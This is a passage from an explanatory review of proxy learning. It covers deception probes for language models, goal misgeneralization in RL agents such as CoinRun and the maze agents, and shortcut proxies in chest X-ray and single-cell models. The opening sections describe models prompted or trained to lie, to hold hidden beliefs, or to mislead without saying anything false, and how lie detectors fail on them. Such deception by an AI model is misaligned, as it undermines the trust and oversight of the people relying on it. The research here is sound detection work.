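To test whether the models use the recovered direction, Jayabahu also added it to their activations. In the rewarded Gemma, this produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. In the rewarded Qwen model, adding a much larger amount raised truthful answers to 56.9% on rival trials where the bit was 1. However, each test added the same amount on every trial, which could simply have made the model more likely to answer "1". The experiments therefore don't establish that the models use the direction. *Representation in large language models* requires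 such use, among other things, before decodable information counts as a representation.

In the instructed Gemma, the ally-fitted direction influenced answers more than the mixed-fitted one, although the mixed-fitted one was better for reading the truth. Adding the ally-fitted direction in varying amounts moved the rate of truthful answers on those trials between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% to 52% for the mixed-fitted direction.

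### Detecting an instruction instead of a lie

Deception probes can confuse lying with another variable if their training labels record only whether the prompt told the model to lie. With equally many honest and deceptive prompts, Jayabahu calculates that this label agrees with actual lying at a rate of

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is how often the model lies under that kind of prompt. If it never lies under honest prompts and lies 60% of the time under deceptive ones, the labels agree on 80% of examples. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't state the bit at all. Probes could still separate honest from deceptive instructions, so high accuracy on this task doesn't by itself show lie detection.

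*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. On prompted lies, all four detectors improved with model capability across 31 models. On the trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities performed much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison partly favours the judge, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. The drop is consistent with the other detectors having learned cues from prompts to lie, but it doesn't prove that they had.

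Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. A probe that tracks truth should give these misleading but true statements a high score.

### How much the input text gives away

A probe may also succeed because the wording of its input reveals the answer. Garg checked several published probes for this with the headroom method, in which the floor is what one can predict from simple inputs, here counts of short strings of letters or words. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because nobody could calculate its true value. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for the other variables.

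| What the probe predicts | Floor from the text | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of users | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Truth of Spanish translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth of negated translations, after training on cities and their negations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |

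Probes predict user attributes such as age and education from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so their wording is enough to explain the probes' accuracy. The model may still represent the attributes, but that accuracy is not evidence for or against this.

The result for geography depends on the scale. Place names alone predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.61 worldwide and 0.46 in the United States, since spelling often reflects language and region. Probes on Llama-2 still closed 63% to 77% of the gap between those scores and a perfect score, which supports the claim that the model represents location at those scales. Within New York City, the larger model's score of 0.36 was within the margin of error of the names-only score and the smaller model's was below it, so borough names and numbers in the text could explain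 both models' results.

For truth, the floor was near chance within most data sets but reached 0.97 to 0.99 on comparisons of numbers, where the number words almost determine the answer. A high probe score on those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth. Transfer to another topic is much stronger evidence, because word cues learned from number comparisons don't help with Spanish translations.

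A baseline that uses only counts of letters and words can't measure how plausible a language model finds a statement, so a probe that beats it may still be tracking plausibility. The negated translations are stronger evidence against this. Plausibility and truth had a correlation of −0.89 on these statements in LLaMA-2-70B, so a probe that tracked plausibility should have scored well below chance, but the scores were at least 0.96. The probes could still be tracking common belief, because people who know both languages would agree on nearly all of these translations.

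## Game-playing agents that pursue a correlate of the goal

Although a probe can follow a correlate of truth without affecting the language model it reads, a game-playing agent that follows a correlate of its goal may go to the wrong place. Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. If the goal always coincides with something else in training, the reward doesn't determine which of the two the agent will seek.

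*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep networks. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what earned it reward. This can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly.

### CoinRun

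CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

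Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. In the remaining 41%, it left the coin behind, died or got stuck.

An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so a score of 59% does not by itself show that the trained agent was pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues measured this effect with a simple program that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, and it collected 55.50% of the coins. The trained agent was also better at surviving, which could explain its lead of 3.6 points.

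Armstrong and colleagues also tested ACE, a proprietary method from the company where some of them worked. ACE uses unlabelled pictures from the new levels to generate two reward functions that both fit the training data, much as *Diversify and Disambiguate* does with classifiers. After a person chose one of the two, further training on it raised the score to 71.70%. When the two rewards were averaged instead, with no human choice, the score was 65.42%.

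### Why continued competence matters

An agent can also fail in a new environment because its skills stop working. Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the contrast of the image that the CoinRun agent receives. When the coin is moved instead, the agent still dodges monsters and crosses gaps, but it uses these skills to pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. In training, it had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that did so. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and kept losing points, although it could observe its losses. It would have lost no points by standing still, so its competence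 made the outcome worse.

By Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent's failure in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) is closer to one of capability, though the paper presents it as goal misgeneralization. The agent was trained with the goal always in the top right corner, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava around it. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is a readable decision tree, so the problem was visible before any test.

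Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test that compares how probable a route is for an agent heading towards some goal and for a device that merely reacts to what is in front of it. On a small grid, routes to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for routes that wandered at random after a change of starting point. However, the researchers wrote these routes themselves, and the calculation is impractical for CoinRun, where they judged the agent competent by watching it play.

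### How many levels must separate the goals

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. More limited variation can also be enough. The web page *coinrun videos* describes an agent that was trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand 20% of the level and then collected coins wherever they were. But in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location unless it had appeared across quite a large region in training.

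Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose a mouse finds cheese in the top left corner in all but a fraction α of its training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the ordinary mazes. If the reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops within ε of the best possible average reward, and α ≤ ε, it may produce this mouse. Their theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't model which solutions a network tends to learn.

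One remedy is to train on the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of nearly 1 when the cheese is far from the corner and zero in an ordinary maze, where the cheese is in the corner, so the method trains it more often on mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. A policy that sees the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after a distribution shift.

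In practice, it matters how the method finds the exceptions.

- With ordinary random sampling, the corner-seeking mouse needed about 10% exceptions to learn to follow the cheese. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%.
- In a second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish. Random sampling already worked with 1% exceptions.
- In a third, agents had to collect keys to open chests. One regret-based method did worse than random sampling, because it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own past results, and the agent had rarely done well on the exceptions.

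The most advanced method, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to one level in 100,000. This calculation is possible only in simple games. If training contains no exceptions, the method has none to repeat unless it can create them by editing levels.

### "Move right" and its rivals

Several descriptions fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues suggest "move right" but also consider "go to a tall, left-facing wall". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. On ordinary levels with a moved coin, an agent doing any of these would end up in the same place.

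To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable.

| Description | Coin moved, solid wall | Coin moved, permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| get the coin | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| go to the wall or the coin's old place | runs to the wall | stops there or returns |
| move right | runs to the wall | passes through |
| observed | runs to the wall | passed through 114 times out of 114 |

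The result is strong evidence against describing the agent as heading for the wall or the coin's old location. Other descriptions remain possible, such as "get as far as possible from the start". Levels where the agent starts in the middle or at the right could test this.

The critic, a second part of the same network, seemed to track a different correlate. During training, it estimates future reward, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. On levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent through it. The goal one infers for the network can therefore depend on whether one looks at the critic's output or the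 actor's.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of the disc-and-background problem for agents. If two goals have the same best policies throughout training, optimal behaviour in training is compatible with either goal. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals may fit an agent's behaviour, and their definition doesn't require the agent to represent any of them internally. Under that definition, "the agent pursues the right-hand end" summarises its behaviour over a stated range of levels. The summary is still useful because it correctly predicts that the agent will skip coins it could easily reach.

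### Activations that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares of each maze. They tested it on more than 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the paths to the cheese and the top right corner separated at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "goes to the corner" is a poor description of its behavior.

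One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 whose activations followed the cheese when they moved it. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with values from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the point where the paths separate. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

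A second comparison gave weaker results. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, the swaps changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was at a random location and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The cheese channels seem to carry other information too, since swapping them had a larger effect than swapping random channels even when the cheese was in the same place. The averages are small partly because many squares have only one sensible move.

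The most direct test was to edit a single activation out of 32,768. Raising the activation at one point on channel 55's grid often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes, it was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step direct path only about 1% of the time. Placing cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

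When an agent passes distant cheese, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it failed to detect the cheese or detected it without acting on it. Even when the researchers wrote positions directly into the channels, the agent was also harder to steer towards those far from its usual route to the corner. Some of the failure must therefore arise after this layer, in how the network uses the position.

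It is less clear that the channels represent a goal. Mini and colleagues also recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the activations, then subtracted that difference. The agent usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden, as one would expect from removing a perception. The case for calling the cheese's position a goal is that later layers often steer the agent to whatever position the channels indicate.

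### Two goals or one trade-off

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was near the point where the paths separated, or near the corner.

An agent with a single objective could also produce this pattern, without two goals that switch on and off. If it gave some value to both places, and less to distant ones, it would choose the cheese when the cheese was close. One of the three distances was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which shouldn't matter to an ideal maze solver because it has to walk round the walls. But leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%.

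Better evidence for separate influences comes from combining edits. Mini and colleagues derived a second change in activations by opening a path further into the top right corner. Adding this change drew the agent to the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese difference produced both effects at once. However, subtracting the corner change didn't make the agent avoid the corner, and adding the cheese difference didn't make it seek cheese more. The network evidently combines at least two influences on where it goes, but they identified no channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese.

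### How earlier goals persist

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on another object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

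The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training had required a consistent ranking. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object in a new pair the agent would choose more often.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The studies used different objects and training, and the earlier result comes from only one pair of objects. Neither preference therefore seems to be a general rule.

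Brown and Young use a simple model to explain the effects of earlier training. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each training stage changes only the values of the current goal's features, until they sum to a fixed target. The results below are for the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn and the target is 4.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
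|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, red keeps its value although the agent received no reward for red in the second stage. The cross gains value in both stages, which leaves less for black to acquire. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, this agent would choose the red one with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, despite having trained most recently on a black object.

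The trained agents showed all three effects. Brown and Young fitted the full model, which also allows some features to be learned faster or confused with others, only to one-stage agents, and it then predicted the choices of two-stage agents. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same type of network.

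### A language model that asks one question too many

Brown and Young were motivated partly by the fact that modern language models also go through several training stages, but their experiment doesn't test whether the same pattern holds in those models. Shah and colleagues give an example that needed no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues in which it asked a user for the unknown values in expressions such as x + y − 3 and then evaluated them. Every expression had exactly two unknowns.

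Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it hadn't learned to always ask two questions. But when an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. That goal fits all ten examples as well as the intended one does.

The rule "Continue the dialogue in the same format" would also fit the model's behavior, without assuming that the model has a goal about questions. The example shows that a language model can keep its arithmetic skills while following an unintended rule, but it involves one model from before 2023 in a short dialogue. It is weak evidence of how often current language-model agents, which take many actions and receive feedback on them, would do the same.

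## Proxies found in medical and biological models

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun already knew which correlate the agent might be following. In hospital and laboratory data, nobody has planted a proxy, and a network may follow one that nobody has thought of. Researchers often look for such proxies by external validation, which means testing the network on data from a source not used in its training.

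### Pneumonia and the source hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The table shows how often each network ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it (the AUROC).

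| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Each of the two networks trained at a single hospital did worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the scores there are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

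On a pooled test set from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both scored 0.931, much higher than on either hospital's pictures alone. The pooled test also compares patients from different hospitals, and recognising the hospital is often enough to rank those correctly. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of pictures had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture has an AUROC of

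(1 + a − b)/2,

where a is the share of pneumonia pictures that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of other pictures that do. In these data a is about 0.91 and b about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the patient's lungs entirely.

The network's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana because the pooled score had exaggerated how well it could recognise pneumonia. The fall doesn't mean that training on both hospitals made the network worse elsewhere, since its Indiana score was the highest of the three.

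The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray helped, but covering them would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

This shows that the information was available, but a different network might not use it. To test whether a network would use it, Zech and colleagues varied how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals in the training data. They drew five groups, each with 10,000 NIH patients, 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

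| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the pooled test, but they did no better in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence that the networks used the hospital as a proxy than a drop in performance at a new site would be, because the researchers changed the correlation between hospital and diagnosis while keeping the hospitals the same. In the two most unequal groups, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76, so those networks must also have used something else. The Indiana scores are too imprecise to show that the imbalance made the networks worse there.

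### Why a drop at a new site doesn't identify the proxy

The three sources also differed in their patients and labels. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most Mount Sinai pictures came from portable machines used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, with an average age of 63, compared with 50 in Indiana and 47 at NIH. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's pictures counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A network that looked only at the lungs could score differently at each site for any of these reasons.

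A model's performance can also drop without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered almost another year of the pandemic.

"Hospital" may itself combine several proxies. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, appearing in 41.1% of portable X-rays compared with 32.8% in the emergency department, so the department could also serve as a proxy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with light and dark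 reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the X-rays themselves.

### COVID-19 labels that matched the data source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often drew their images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* notes that most published studies took their uninfected examples from a database of children aged one to five. When the infected patients are adults, a network can separate the two groups by body size.

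DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt classifiers of this kind. Their first data set combined COVID-negative radiographs from NIH with a small online collection of COVID-positive ones, many of them cut from scientific publications. The second combined a negative and a positive collection, both from the Valencia region of Spain. As with the black discs on dark backgrounds, a network could get nearly every training label right by recognising which collection an image came from.

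DeGrave and colleagues trained classifiers on each of two data sets and tested them on both. Classifiers trained on the first had an AUROC of 0.992 on new pictures from the same sources and 0.76 on the second data set. For classifiers trained on the second, the AUROC was 0.995 on new pictures from the same sources and 0.70 on the first. Their advantage over chance (0.5) therefore fell by about half in the first case and 60% in the second.

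The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models generalised no better, so the network's size was not the cause. The labels were another possible cause, because the Spanish data labelled an image positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test, even if the lungs looked normal. The drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These results make it more likely that the network relied on a proxy, but they do not show what the proxy was.

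### Saliency maps, generated pictures and edits

To find out what the classifiers used, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's answer. Their method gradually blends a comparison image into the original. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, multiplies this by the difference between the two images at that pixel, and averages the results over many comparison images.

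The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to diagnose COVID-19. A map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights an upper corner, for example, the network could be responding to a marker, the patient's shoulder or the brightness of the border.

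Next, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative pictures look like positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered pictures the opposite label. Because the generative networks learned from the pictures and not from the classifiers, their changes are best read as differences between the two sources. The networks also changed several features at once, so the reversed labels don't show which changes affected the classifiers.

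Editing one feature of an image at a time gives more specific evidence of what a classifier relies on. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative chest X-ray and recorded the classifier's log-odds for COVID-19.

| Picture | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative, given the positive picture's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | just under 50% |
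| positive, given the negative picture's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.7% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative picture's score as much as the marker did, and none lowered the positive picture's score as much. The marker's effect on the classifier was therefore not just a reaction to an edited picture. The classifier still called the positive picture positive, so it must also have had other evidence. Moving the shoulders of another negative picture to its top corners raised the log-odds from −11.24 to −4.77, which is still a probability below 1%.

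These edits identify two proxies that the classifiers used, but they don't show how much of the classifiers' accuracy came from each. One way to estimate that would be to swap or remove the markers in the whole test set and measure the AUROC again.

Researchers can also check data for shortcuts before training a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell positive from negative cases in a data set, the shortcut is present. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

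One of those three was BIMCV, a source of the Spanish images that DeGrave and colleagues used. The two findings are compatible because they paired BIMCV's positive cases with negative ones from elsewhere, which could have created the shortcut. The tests also cover only the properties they were designed for, and they don't show whether a classifier uses a shortcut that is present.

### Proxies that also work at a new hospital

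A network that relies on a proxy can still do well in external validation if the proxy has the same relation to the disease at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both of their data sets. Patients were also positioned differently in positive and negative cases, in a similar way in both data sets. The external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may therefore partly reflect proxies. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the drop in performance on external data and from the proxies present in both data sets, without directly measuring how much the lungs contributed.

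Medical treatment can create a proxy for the condition it treats. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often drain it through a tube. Zech and colleagues note that these tubes appear in many of the NIH chest X-rays labelled as pneumothorax. They suggest that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the trapped air, but they did not test this. Other hospitals use the same treatment, so testing the network there might not reveal the problem.

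A stratified test could reveal this proxy by scoring patients with and without a drain separately. Suppose 80% of pneumothorax pictures and 5% of other pictures show a drain. By the formula for the hospital rule, a network that detected only drains would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.88. If we removed the pneumothorax pictures with drains, its AUROC would be (1 + 0 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The remaining pneumothorax patients have not yet been treated, so they are the ones an emergency department most needs to find.

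For a real network, a higher score on patients with drains would be weaker evidence that the network relies on the drain, since treated and untreated cases may also differ in severity. Removing only the drain from a picture would separate its effect from that of severity. Both tests require someone to suspect the drain first, and the stratified test also needs labels that identify which pictures show one.

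### Sequencing depth and the single-cell model scGPT

In biology, a measurement's quality can be a proxy for the quantity researchers want to study. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells. A gene's counts vary partly because its activity differs between cells, and partly because the machine reads only a sample of the molecules. The variation from sampling shrinks as sequencing depth (roughly, the amount of RNA read) increases.

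In October 2026, Garg tested how much of the real variation is encoded in scGPT, a foundation model (a large model trained for many uses) for single-cell data. If dᵢ is the depth for a gene in cell i and b is the gene's real variability between cells, the probe's target was

T = log Σ 1/(1/dᵢ + b).

This has the same form as log S₁ in the meta-analysis experiment, with 1/dᵢ as the sampling variance and b as the hidden variance.

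As with log S₁, the target depends less on the hidden variance when the measurements are noisy. With two cells at depths of 100 and 1,000, the sum is 1,100 if b is 0 and about 36 if b is 0.05. At depths of 1 and 2, where the measurements are noisier, the sum only falls from 3 to about 2.8 for the same change in b.

Since the true b is unknown for real genes, Garg randomly split the cells in each data set into two halves. One half supplied the estimate of b used as the target, and the other supplied the depths, the counts and scGPT's input. The floor uses depth alone, and the ceiling uses both depths and counts. U is again the share of the headroom between them that the probe recovered.

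| Cells | Floor (depth alone) | scGPT probe | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood, 10,000 cells | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| blood, several donors | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| breast tumour | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| lung tumour | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

The probe scored much higher on the first blood data set than on the second but recovered about the same share beyond depth in both. A predictor given only the depths would score 0.60 on the first, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that a model represents biological variability, but only 0.06 on the lung data. Garg concludes that scGPT encodes real variability beyond depth, but only partially.

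In these data, the "depth alone" floor reflects what one can predict from how abundant a gene's RNA is. Garg calculated a gene's depth in a cell as the cell's total count multiplied by the gene's share of all counts. Every gene in a data set was measured in the same cells, so the depths of two genes differ only because their shares differ.

The values of U may also understate what scGPT encodes. Garg compressed its activations to 64 dimensions before probing them, but did not compress the inputs used for the floor and ceiling. And if scGPT discards information about depth, a probe on its activations alone will predict T less well even where scGPT fully encodes b. Also giving the probe the depths, as Garg did for the meta-analysis networks, would test this.

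For scGPT, Garg reports only the depth floor. A richer floor could lower U, because other simple statistics might predict part of what Garg credits to the model. Garg checked for this in TabPFN, a model for tabular data, after fine-tuning it on molecular properties. The probes predicted two electron energies, and Garg compared them with four increasingly detailed floors. The simplest used only a molecule's composition and charge, and the most detailed added its rough shape and several physical properties. From the simplest floor to the most detailed, U fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 for one energy and from 0.86 to 0.82 for the other.

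Garg also cites several audits from 2024 to 2026 in which single-cell models often failed to beat simple baselines. One of them, Kendiukhov (2026), found that the apparent biological structure in the attention patterns of scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer, added nothing beyond simple statistics about each gene. This doesn't contradict Garg's partial positive result, because attention patterns and activations can carry different information. Neither result shows whether scGPT uses the variability that a probe can decode.
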